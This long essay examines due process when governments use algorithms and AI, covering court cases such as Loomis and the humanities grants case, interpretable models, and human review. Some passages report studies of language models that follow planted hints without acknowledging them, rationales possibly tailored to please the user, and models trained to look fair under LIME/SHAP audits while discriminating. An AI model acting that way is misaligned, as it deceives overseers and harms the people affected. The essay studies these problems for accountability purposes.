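A year before the Houston ruling, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider risk scores calculated by a secret method when sentencing a defendant. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked the car to a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that a person will offend again, and they rated him high-risk. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge their accuracy because the company that made COMPAS would not disclose how it weighted the factors.

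In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's due process challenge to the use of a proprietary risk score at his sentencing. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information that went into the score, which came from his own answers and public records. The sentencing judge had also relied on other grounds and said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But the court held that a judge may not use the score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and must explain the sentence on other grounds.

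Any report that includes the score must also warn in writing that the company refuses to disclose its weights, that no study has validated the score on Wisconsin's population, and that research suggests such scores may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

In a footnote to his Houston ruling, Smith described the decision as a case about a "non-determinative factor". That distinction best reconciles the two rulings. Houston had also argued that its score was only one factor that a hearing officer might consider, but Smith did not believe it, because the school board had made low scores a ground for ending contracts and had set targets for removing the people who received them.

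The warnings are a weak safeguard for the defendant. A judge who reads them learns that the scores are open to question in general, but Loomis complained that he could not show whether his own score was wrong. The limits on how judges may use the score protect defendants better, if judges observe them. But if a score may not affect the length of a sentence, it is hard to see why a judge needs it at sentencing.

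### Michigan, Arkansas and Tennessee

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to detect fraud. The agency accused tens of thousands of people, and when officials re-examined about 22,000 findings that no human had checked, they reversed 93 per cent. Many people learned of the accusation only after the state had begun to take their wages or tax refunds. In the most important ruling, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court let them sue the state for damages for violating their due process rights under the state constitution. Michigan settled for $20 million. The plaintiffs argued that the agency had taken their money without adequate notice or a chance to respond, so the court did not have to decide whether the software's findings could be explained.

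**Arkansas.** In 2016 the state replaced nurses' decisions about hours of home care with an algorithm based, like Nebraska's, on an interRAI assessment. Many people lost hours. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld an order against the system because the department had not given the public proper notice of the change, as the state's administrative procedure law required. The same remedy suits Citron's example from Colorado. But an agency can easily meet the notice requirement by publishing an incomprehensible formula and inviting comments on it.

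TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, used an eligibility system that cut off people who still qualified, partly because it did not always check every category that might cover them. After a trial, a federal judge ruled in *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024) that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the due process clause and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The software applied rules that officials had chosen, and the state could have explained any individual result if it had looked. The Florida lawsuit over Medicaid notices is similar.

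### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

Generative AI reached the courts in a case about federal grants. In April 2025 more than 1,400 scholars, museums and other recipients learned that the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, was ending their grants, together worth over $100 million. The grants to end were chosen mainly by Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two men in their twenties with no experience of awarding grants, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending. The following account is from Judge Colleen McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

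The endowment's staff had already rated its recent grants by how closely they related to "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Fox took the grants that staff had marked as not applicable and gave ChatGPT the short description of each. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no, add an explanation and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

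ChatGPT returned a yes for a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes, a project to preserve recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, and a discussion series on Chinese American veterans. The reason in its output for the last was that the series would recognise their contributions. It returned a no for a similar programme that served veterans in West Texas, with the reason that the programme "focuses on veterans".

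McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred that Fox wanted grounds for cancelling grants and had supplied them to please him. That is possible, but her only evidence was the answers themselves, and the wording of the question may be enough to explain them, because almost any humanities project relates "at all" to some group of people.

Fox pasted the answers into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent it to Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, who did not know ChatGPT had written them. McDonald asked Fox to keep the grants whose rationales showed no connection to DEI, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Fox then sent the letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

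The recipients never saw the rationales. In one version of the letter, the agency told them that their grants no longer served its "needs and priorities" and that it was redirecting money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". It also accused each of them of materially failing to comply with the terms of the grant, although nobody had made that finding.

McMahon ruled for the recipients in May 2026 on three grounds:

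- **Authority.** Congress had given power over these grants to the endowment's chairperson and none to DOGE, and the president could not make up the difference with an executive order.
- **Speech.** Officials had ended grants because of the views they seemed to express, or because the Biden administration had awarded them, and the First Amendment forbids both.
- **Equal protection.** Officials had used race, religion, sex and similar traits to pick out grants to end.

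She permanently blocked the government from enforcing the terminations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026).

None of this is a ruling on procedural due process, because McMahon did not decide whether the recipients should have had notice or a hearing. The guarantee of equal protection against the federal government comes from the Fifth Amendment's due process clause, but it concerns whom officials may treat differently. The recipients did not have to prove a protected interest in their grants, because the government may not withdraw even a discretionary benefit as a punishment for speech. McMahon also did not decide the claims under the federal Administrative Procedure Act, the natural place for a ruling on unexplained decisions. Recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had made it doubtful that a trial court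 could hear those claims.

The first ground resembles Coke's objection to royal proclamations, and even the legal-authority reading of "the law of the land" would support it.

The case also shows how much a court depends on recorded reasons. The government produced 27 documents and maintained that they were the whole record. In December 2025 McMahon found in them "no contemporaneous explanation of how grants were selected for termination". She ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents, including the evidence that Fox had used ChatGPT. His spreadsheets became the evidence against the government. The rationale for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Louisianans during Reconstruction, was that the event had "significantly impacted Black civil rights". If Fox had asked ChatGPT for only a yes or no, the recipients would have found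 it much harder to prove that their grants were terminated because of race.

ChatGPT's rationales may not have matched how it reached its answers. That did not matter here because Fox had adopted the rationales as his own, and he defended several of them under oath, including the one about Colfax.

The government argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that Fox had selected the tool, written the question and used the answers, and that nobody could point to any grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. She held that once officials adopt an AI system's classifications in an official decision, the classifications are the government's own. An agency that relies on a model whose workings it does not understand therefore cannot disown an unlawful ground by attributing it to the model, and if the agency does not know the ground, it cannot show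 that the ground was lawful.

### How far the rulings go

Courts have made some demands repeatedly. An agency that cuts a benefit must tell the person what changed in her case and what evidence it relied on. It must let her see and use the material behind her score, even if a company owns that material. If the score effectively decides the outcome, she must have some way to check it. Of these judges, only Winmill ordered an agency to test its software regularly. The Ninth Circuit has endorsed the first of these demands, and the order in the Florida case survived an appeal. The others rest mainly on the decisions of Winmill and Smith.

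None of these judges required an agency to use an interpretable model, publish source code or have a human make the decision. None held a system unconstitutional solely because nobody could explain how it reached its results. The scores in Houston were a "black box" to the teachers, as their expert put it, only because SAS would not disclose how it calculated them. The company's engineers presumably understood the method.

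An agency could therefore meet Smith's objection with a model that is public but still incomprehensible. Suppose Houston had replaced the SAS software with a large machine-learned model, published the code and all its internal numbers, and given teachers the data. A teacher could hire an expert to run the model again and confirm that it returned −2.01. She could thus repeat the test, as the controllers in *Banks* had wanted to do. But neither she nor the district would know why her students' results had produced that number.

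Winmill's approach requires more of a machine-learned model, although he developed it for a simple sum. His notice had to give "the reasons for the budget reduction", and rerunning a model does not supply any. But the form he sketched, on which the assessor records which answers changed and why, depends on the simplicity of Idaho's formula. That formula adds and subtracts fixed amounts, so anyone can trace a changed answer to a change in dollars. In a machine-learned model, the same answer may raise one person's budget and lower another's, depending on the rest of the file. An agency could truthfully record on Winmill's form that a man now dresses himself better, even though that answer had nothing to do with his smaller budget.

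## Whether an AI system can give reasons that a human can check

Step 4 of the argument requires reasons that a person with the power to change the result can follow, check against the record and reject. Whether software can give such reasons depends on how it reaches its results and on what produces the explanation. A hypothetical case shows how much this varies.

Ruth Hale is 74, and her state has paid for a home aide for three years. According to her renewal file, she needs help with bathing and meals, fell twice in the past year and lives with her adult son. The programme keeps people whose need score is 50 or more. Hale scores 42, so the state stops paying for her aide.

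### One denial explained four ways

**An itemised formula.** If the state uses a points formula, its letter can print the whole calculation.

| Entry | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 10 |
| Needs help with bathing | +18 |
| Needs help with meals | +12 |
| Two falls, at 5 points each | +10 |
| Lives with another adult | −8 |
| **Total (50 needed)** | **42** |

Hale can contest any line of the table. If her son moved out in March, the last entry is wrong, her score is 50 and she keeps the aide. She can also see that no line covers her failing memory, and ask why. She can't learn from the table why living with another adult lowers her score by eight points, or why the deduction is the same when that adult works nights. A formula can be easy to follow and still be badly made, as Idaho's budget tool was.

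**Feature weights.** Suppose the score comes instead from a machine-learned model too complex to print. The state can run a second program that estimates how much each fact affected the score. One common method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of Hale's file, collects the model's score for each and fits a simple formula to the results. Another, SHAP, divides the score among the facts by averaging how much each one adds across different combinations with the others. Her letter might list "lives with another adult, −9; bathing, +16; meals, +6; falls, +3".

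She can check those facts, and she can object if a weight has the wrong sign. But a single weight per fact cannot show how the model combines them. Going by the −9, she would score 51 without her son in the house, yet the model might score her corrected file at only 45 because of how it combines her living situation with her age and her falls.

**A counterfactual explanation** states the smallest change in a person's data that would have changed the decision. Hale's would read, "You would have kept your aide if you had lived alone." This is short and true of the model, and it helps her if her son has moved out. But she learns nothing from it about the rest of her file, so if the assessor forgot to record that she needs help getting out of bed, she has no reason to look for the omission. There is also usually more than one such explanation. Under the points formula, Hale would also have kept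 her aide if she had fallen four times, so someone has to choose which explanation to print.

**A language model's own rationale.** The state might give the whole file to a language model and ask for a decision with reasons. Hale's letter could then read, "Mrs Hale needs help with bathing and meals, but her son lives with her and can provide it." Of the four, this explanation is the easiest to challenge, because she can use her son's work schedule to refute the claim that he can provide the help. It is also the only one that may have no connection to how the software reached the result. If a caseworker had typed "probably no longer qualifies" at the top of the file, that remark might have determined the decision without appearing in the letter.

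### Interpretable models and Garrett's argument

The points formula is the simplest kind of interpretable model, one whose actual calculation a person can read. Others can capture more complicated patterns. A shallow decision tree works like a flowchart with a few yes-or-no questions. In an additive model, each fact has its own curve in place of a fixed number of points, so the third fall might add more than the first. The score is the sum:

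score = *f₁*(age) + *f₂*(falls) + *f₃*(help with bathing) + …

Anyone with the curves can look up Hale's value on each and add up the values. Some versions also include a surface for a pair of facts, such as age and falls, and a designer can draw that surface as a contour map.

A model labeled a "glass box" may still produce results that no one can read. Koike (2026) points out in *BAM* that popular methods often produce surfaces for pairs of variables so irregular that a practitioner cannot compare them with what experts know. Koike's alternative restricts every surface to a simple bell-like shape. On six test datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and came close to more complex models that include pairs of variables. An agency that buys an "interpretable" system should therefore check whether its hearing officers can work through a case with it.

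Brandon Garrett, a Duke law professor, argues that using software does not change what the government owes, so a person still needs to know the grounds for a decision and have a chance to answer them. He holds that a black box offers no notice because it does not disclose its factors, so nobody can tell the person the grounds. Interpretable models do disclose their factors, and he says they perform just as well. Governments therefore face a choice, he told Duke Law, between interpretable AI "that actually provides due process" and black box AI "that provides none".

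That last step affects the *Mathews* test. If an interpretable model is as accurate as the black box, the government gives up little by using it and has almost no interest to weigh against the individual's. *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), by Garrett and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, makes a similar case for criminal courts. It proposes a presumption in favour of interpretable AI, which the government could overcome only with strong evidence.

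They use "black box" both for models that are too complex to understand and for models that their owners keep secret. Some of their best evidence concerns secrecy. New York City's medical examiner used its own software to analyse mixtures of DNA, and the city stopped using it after a federal judge ordered the release of the source code and accuracy problems came to light. Disclosure was enough to expose that program, and might have been for Houston's teacher scores, but it would not be enough for a model whose own engineers cannot explain why it gave Hale a 42.

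For a model like that, Garrett is right about half of what a notice must contain. The state could still tell Hale the legal standard, for instance that the programme serves people who cannot live safely without an aide, and send her the file. But it could not tell her which facts in the file put her below the standard, and those are the facts she needs to answer.

### Rane's stronger claim

Rane argues that current AI is "fundamentally incompatible" with due process. The main problem with older scoring tools was secrecy, which a court could remedy by ordering disclosure. With a large modern model, she writes, disclosure would not be enough, because even developers who used the best available methods and published everything could not fully explain a decision.

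Her incompatibility claim is persuasive for deep networks and language models that decide cases by themselves, but her own survey of the technology doesn't support it for every automated decision system. She describes regression formulas as the easiest to examine, single shallow decision trees as quite interpretable, and "random forests", which combine many trees, as among the hardest to put into plain English. Neural networks become difficult to interpret after only a few layers. She considers language models the worst candidates for decisions about benefits, partly because people without technical training may believe that a system that writes fluent explanations has explained itself. She writes that banning statistical tools like those used for disability budgets makes no sense, and that officials should instead be extremely open about them.

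Rane also sets a higher standard than the courts have. She wants to know what causes a model's output, and she notes that even a regression formula does not establish that one thing causes another in the world. The Supreme Court's cases entitle a person to the rule and the facts that make it apply to her. The points table gives Hale both, whether or not living with her son causes her to need less care.

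### What accuracy costs

Garrett and Rudin call it a myth that interpretable models make more mistakes, at least in criminal justice, where the records are full of errors that lawyers and judges can catch only if they understand the model. Their claim answers a common objection to a right to reasons, which is that giving some people reasons would mean less accurate models and so wrong decisions for others.

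Recent evidence suggests that the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model is often small but not always zero. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black-box model ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for an additive model. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes research in which opaque models were somewhat more accurate on 16 prediction tasks from drug research, as well as a study of real public-policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

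An interpretable model may also take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets and found that the ones built to be as simple as possible took significantly longer. An agency spends that extra time when it builds the model, not with each decision.

These results come mostly from tables of facts about people or things, which is what most benefit files contain. They provide little evidence about photographs or long medical notes, which are not lists of facts that a formula could add up. An agency has a better argument for using a complex model to read a doctor's narrative than to score a questionnaire.

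An interpretable model that is less accurate than a black box may still leave fewer people wrongly denied, because people can correct mistakes they can see. Suppose a black box wrongly denies 200 of 4,000 people and an interpretable model wrongly denies 240. If appeals against the black box seldom succeed, the interpretable model would end up with fewer wrongful denials once more than about one in six of the 240 used the printed calculation to get the mistake corrected. Whether that many would appeal is uncertain, because few of Idaho's participants were able to.

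### Explanations added afterwards

An agency that keeps a black-box model can attach a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method such as LIME or SHAP produces after the fact. Hale's list of feature weights was one such explanation. The basic problem, as *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) explains, is that someone who challenges such a list is challenging an approximation of the model that a different system constructed using different logic. The lists can also be unstable, so two people with nearly identical files and the same result may receive quite different ones.

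The quality of the approximation depends on the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that, without assumptions about how simple or stable a model is, common post-hoc explanations reveal nothing useful about it. SHAP, for example, is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. The paper also conjectures that these methods can usefully explain every decision only if the model is already simple. If so, they work best on models simple enough that an agency could have printed the calculation instead.

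A dishonest developer can also exploit the method. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments on models that discriminated when predicting people's income or risk of reoffending. LIME and SHAP consistently reported fair-looking grounds, and the models lost little accuracy. Both methods test a model on artificial files, so a developer can train the system to recognise those files and apply a fair formula to them, while applying the discriminatory one to real people. An auditor who relies on the explanations may miss this, though inspecting the model directly can reveal it.

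Post-hoc explanations help engineers find faults, and an honest agency's list may be roughly right. But a hearing officer needs to know whether correcting a fact would change Hale's result, and an estimate from another program does not establish that.

### Planting a hint

Language models raise the same problem in a more persuasive form, because the explanation comes from the system that made the decision. Researchers test such explanations by adding something to the input that should not affect the decision and checking whether the model mentions it.

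Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put 498 multiple-choice exam questions to 12 publicly downloadable "reasoning" models, which generate a long working text before the final answer. Each model answered every question first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. Young counted a model as influenced by the hint if it switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint given in words. Another language model then judged whether the working text acknowledged the hint.

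| Hint towards the wrong answer | Cases in which the working text acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed it | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed it as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected it | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7 per cent, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The hints with the lowest rates are the most likely to have counterparts in a benefits file. An earlier refusal resembles the model's own previous answer, and a caseworker's or doctor's opinion resembles the professor's. Exam questions differ from welfare decisions, but the results give some reason to fear that a model would repeat last year's refusal and justify it with reasons that look new.

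A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the working texts but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this to mean that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but it may only mean that short answers leave out most of the working. The cause makes no difference to someone like Hale, because an agency that copies the final answer into its letter will usually leave out the hint. The agency could do better by keeping the working text and giving it to her on request.

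The exact percentages are uncertain. A second automatic judging method gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7. Young reported 74.8 per cent for the model DeepSeek-R1. Young modelled the test on a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which had reported 39 per cent for the same model and 25 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably accounts for some of the difference. All these models are older than the ones an agency would buy today.

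*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models succeeded more often. But when researchers had a model work from a rationale, its edits looked more like what a person would choose and changed the decision less often. An agency that tunes its letters until they sound sensible could therefore make them less accurate.

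*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) offers some support for relying on these explanations. People who read a model's explanation were better at predicting its answer when the question changed, though the size of the benefit depended on how researchers changed the question. A language model's rationale is therefore some evidence of what the model relied on, but it is not enough when a person receives nothing else.

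### True reasons that still mislead

Agencies may prefer to let ordinary code decide and use a language model only to write the letter. This avoids the question of how a model reached a decision, since the code's rules are known, but the letter can still fail to give reasons a human can check.

Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for public housing. Its assets exceed the $100,000 limit, and it also owns a home it could live in. Under federal rules, either fact bars admission. A language model given both rules and the application explained only that the family had too many assets. The explanation was true and cited the right regulation, but a family that acted on it would spend down its savings, apply again and be refused because of the house.

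The experiment covered 20 language models and seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance, public housing and student aid. An explanation passed if some change to the facts it cited could reverse the refusal. When several rules applied, explanations from the strongest commercial models passed in 92 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with 23 to 70 per cent for small downloadable models. With four or more independent grounds for refusal, the average for the strongest models fell to 84 per cent. Instructing the weaker models to list every rule that caused the refusal helped all of them, some a great deal.

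Ordinary quality control may miss this fault. Arunkumar V asked three language models to rate whether the reasons in the explanations were correct. They gave high marks to between 84 and 89 per cent of the explanations, and the marks depended little on whether acting on the reasons would work. One of the three was very good at spotting the failures when asked directly whether changing the stated facts would get the request approved.

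The same fault harms people who want to contest a decision. If Hale's letter omits one of two grounds, she may collect evidence against only the ground it states, win that point at her hearing and lose on the other, which she had no chance to answer. Code that applies fixed rules can list every rule the person failed, so the state has no good reason to leave one out. Arunkumar V recommends building explanations directly from the code that makes the decision.

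Software can also help check reasons. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, used a language model to translate California's food assistance rules into formal logic. A separate program then tested whether the explanations counties gave in 50 cases were consistent with those rules. It found legal defects in explanations that looked reasonable to human readers. If an explanation fails the test, it does not justify the result, though the result may be right for another reason. The cases came from the state's registry of appeals, so they are probably worse than average.

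### Why an explanation may not be enough to win

Several recent papers argue that researchers have confused *recourse*, which helps a person who accepts a decision get a different one next time, with *contestation*, which helps a person who thinks a decision is wrong get it reversed. Due process is mainly about contestation, while many explanation methods suit recourse.

Hale's counterfactual would show her that she could qualify by living alone, but not whether the state was right to refuse her as she is. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves a more general version of this point. Suppose Hale learns that a neighbour with an almost identical file kept his aide, and suppose she is right that similar people should get the same result. The model then made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may have been in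 the neighbour's favour. LIME and similar methods have the same limit, since they can reveal an error near her case without showing that the decision about her was wrong. Most models make some errors nearby, so the state could fairly reply that such an error proves little.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would oblige an agency to reconsider, by its own standards.

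- **Wrong data.** Hale proves that her son has moved out, and the model gives a different result when someone enters the correction.
- **Evidence that the model ignores.** A student accused of cheating can show a professor her dated drafts, but a fixed model has no place to put them. Hale's failing memory is in the same position.
- **Disagreement among equally good models.** Developers make many arbitrary choices, including the random numbers that start the training. Different choices produce models that are equally accurate overall and disagree about particular people.

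The third implies a minimum chance of error in Hale's case. Suppose the state could have trained 100 equally good models, of which 70 would end her aide and 30 would keep it. If she ought to keep it, 70 are wrong about her, and if she ought to lose it, 30 are. A model picked at random therefore had at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her, assuming that her data are correct and that the state has no good ground for preferring the model it chose.

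That figure does not prove that Hale should have won, but it is much better evidence than an overall error rate because it concerns her own file. It also shows that she lost partly because the developer happened to start from one random number and not another, which no explanation of the chosen model would mention. The same can happen with interpretable models, since two points formulas can be equally accurate and still give her different results. She could learn from the printed formula how she lost, but not that an equally good formula would have let her keep her aide.

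Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reach a similar view by asking what can go wrong in a decision. A single counterfactual is a poor way to find an error in the data, because it mentions only the facts that would change the result most easily. It also cannot show that the model predicts the wrong thing, as when developers use past health spending as a proxy for medical need. Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions. Freiesleben and colleagues want something similar, along with disclosure of the data.

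Hale could then enter her son's departure, or her need for help getting out of bed, and see how her score changed. Agencies may worry that people will learn which answers bring the most benefits and lie, much as the publisher of Idaho's test feared. Limiting how many questions people can ask the system reduces that risk, and the agency can still demand proof of any fact that matters. For someone the state has already judged, this access is more suitable than a published guide to passing, because she must still show that the changed fact is true.

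How closely an explanation must match the way a system reached its result is partly a choice about values. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, note that people who value contestation mainly for correcting errors may set a different standard from those who value it as a form of respect. They contrast two AI systems designed for courts. ADELE, built for Italian and Bulgarian judges, predicts outcomes but explains only in general terms how it works. Brazil's INACIA uses a language model to sort cases by their legal merit and write specific reasons. Only INACIA gives a litigant reasons to contest, but they may not be the ones that determined the result.

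### Officials who rationalise

Defenders of AI reply that human officials do no better, since they decide on instinct, find a respectable reason afterwards, and may not know what moved them. There is good evidence that people do this. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and most often chose the pair on the far right, though none gave its position as the reason. Young's models closely resemble these shoppers. Huang and Grote report that some critics of a right to explanation therefore call it a double standard, because it holds software to a higher standard than ordinary institutions.

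The comparison does defeat one argument against AI, that due process requires a true account of what caused a decision. Few human decisions would meet that standard, and no court has asked an official to prove what happened in his brain. But the law can test an official's stated reasons without relying on his insight into himself. A lawyer can question him under oath, compare his testimony with his emails and ask why he treated a similar person differently. Justin Fox faced such questioning in the humanities grants case. An official can also lose his job for lying. Rane notes briefly that humans lie too but "can also be held accountable".

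A lawyer can put the same questions to a language model, but its answers are weaker evidence. If asked why it ended Hale's aide, the model will generate new text rather than a memory of the decision, and it faces no penalty for a false answer. The official who adopted its output can testify, but often only about why he trusted the software.

However, an agency can test a model by changing one fact, such as whether Hale lives with her son, and running the case again with everything else the same. It can't do this with a caseworker, who can't forget that fact and decide again. Researchers detected the models' unfaithfulness this way in the hint experiments, which is why there are precise figures for it and none for the caseworker's.

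A language model may give different answers to the same file, so the test must be repeated. Suppose the state runs Hale's file 50 times with the caseworker's remark at the top and 50 times without it. If the model ends her aid 46 times with the remark and 12 times without it, then the remark caused most of the terminations in the first set, whatever reason the letter gave. Hale could use the result to show that the stated reason was not the real one, and a judge could use the same kind of test to check whether an unlawful fact such as race had affected the outcome.

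The test works only if the agency kept the exact version of the model, the instructions and the file, and it may be unable to keep the model if a vendor replaces it. Changing one fact at a time can also give the wrong answer. In the public housing example, removing either the excess assets or the house alone changes nothing, so a tester might conclude that neither mattered, when each was enough to bar the family. A file with 20 facts needs 20 runs to test each fact alone and another 190 to test each pair. A computer can easily do that many runs, but the tester has to think of testing pairs.

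Re-running a case also does not give a reason for the decision. It can show that Hale's score rises when her son leaves the house, but not whether that is a sensible way to measure her need. To judge that, she needs a stated reason that an official is prepared to defend.

An agency that wants to use an opaque model could therefore treat the written grounds as binding. Its letter would list every rule and fact it relies on, and if Hale refuted them, the decision would be overturned even if the model still returned a 42. A hearing officer could compare each ground with the record and reject it, so the grounds would be checkable in the sense step 4 requires. It would matter less whether they matched the model's inner workings, although Hale would still need the right to re-run her case to find a hidden and unlawful ground. The agency would have to bar itself from answering a successful appeal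 with a new reason from the same model. It would also need an official willing to reject the score when the stated grounds did not support it.

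## What the human reviewer adds

Suppose Ruth Hale's letter lists every ground for ending her home care, and one of them is false because her son has moved out. She still loses her aide unless someone with authority reads her answer and acts on it. An agency can therefore give reasons that a human could review, but that no one does. Many agencies promise that an official has the final say, but this means little if the official can't disagree with the software, or never does.

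### What a reviewer needs

Step 4 requires reasons that a person can follow, check against the record and reject, so a review counts only if the reviewer can do all three. To follow the reasons, she needs to see the grounds and know the programme's rules and the software's usual mistakes. To check them, she needs the whole record, including anything Hale has sent in, and enough time to read it. To reject them, she needs the power to change the result and an employer who will not penalise her for using it.

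Official policies cover only part of this. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents. Seven called for "meaningful" human input, but none defined it precisely. Between them, the seven called for reviewers who could overrule the software, understood how it worked and considered all the relevant information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that training should include cases the software is known to get wrong, and that overriding it should not hurt the careers of reviewers whose managers count finished cases.

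Three hypothetical officials might review Hale's case. One has 120 cases in an eight-hour day, or four minutes for each. Her screen shows the software's refusal and a button to approve it. She could open the file and restore the aide, but she would then have to write a justification and get her supervisor's approval. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has had a rule like this for the software that helps its staff screen reports of child neglect. The rule discourages careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the software easier than overriding it. An agency could remove that imbalance by asking for a written sentence whether the official agrees or overrides.

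Another official is an experienced nurse with an hour for each case and full authority, but her screen shows only that Hale scored 42 and needed 50. Because she has nothing to check, she can only approve the refusal or follow a hunch, and neither would give Hale a reason.

The last official reads Hale's file and her reply before seeing the software's result, calls the son, and writes her own decision. She meets all five conditions if her managers give her enough time and do not count reversals against her. At two hours a case, 4,000 cases a year would need between four and five full-time officials, which many programmes could afford. But the software would then contribute very little, and the official may make mistakes that it would have avoided.

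### What happens when people check software

Psychologists have long known that people examine a question less carefully once a machine has suggested an answer, a tendency called automation bias. In 2021 Green wrote that most research showed people to be unreliable overseers of algorithms. London police using live face recognition, for example, judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. There were exceptions, such as Allegheny County, where one evaluation found that staff overrode many of their software's errors.

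Newer experiments show that people also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed wrong advice from an AI system in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent, but both groups failed to follow correct advice about 45 per cent of the time.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of real applicants. The professionals earned more if the people they chose performed well. Some decided without AI. Others saw recommendations from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured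 men and Germans, along with the weight the model gave each characteristic. The researchers told them which kind of model they had.

Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, and they followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory generic one. The generic model still affected their choices, as professionals without AI slightly favoured women, while those who saw its recommendations favoured men. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias, because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, which matters if the reviewer works for an agency that wants to save money.

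Bail judges are the best-studied officials who work with such advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined decisions in one US city and found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, so some people notice things the software misses, but a court would have to measure its judges' performance to learn which ones. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a separate trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and their error rates did not change significantly.

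Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright thinks this may be because judges expect less blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended it. If so, a benefits officer who overrules an algorithm's refusal risks more blame for a mistake than one who accepts it.

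Explanations seldom help reviewers catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong AI advice 40.0 per cent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations made people a little more likely to follow advice whether it was right or wrong.

Some explanations mislead people into accepting an AI's mistakes. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, people with no experience of AI switched 73.3 per cent of the time after a written explanation, compared with 36.9 per cent for people with experience. Bar charts misled the experienced group more often than written explanations did, at 59.0 per cent. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), by contrast, people whose AI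 fact-checker gave explanations that pointed to specific evidence relied on its wrong verdicts no more than people who had no explanation.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason for the mixed results. It reanalyses two experiments and finds that explanations helped people detect deceptive writing, which they could hardly do unaided. The explanations did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, because they added almost nothing to what those people could already see.

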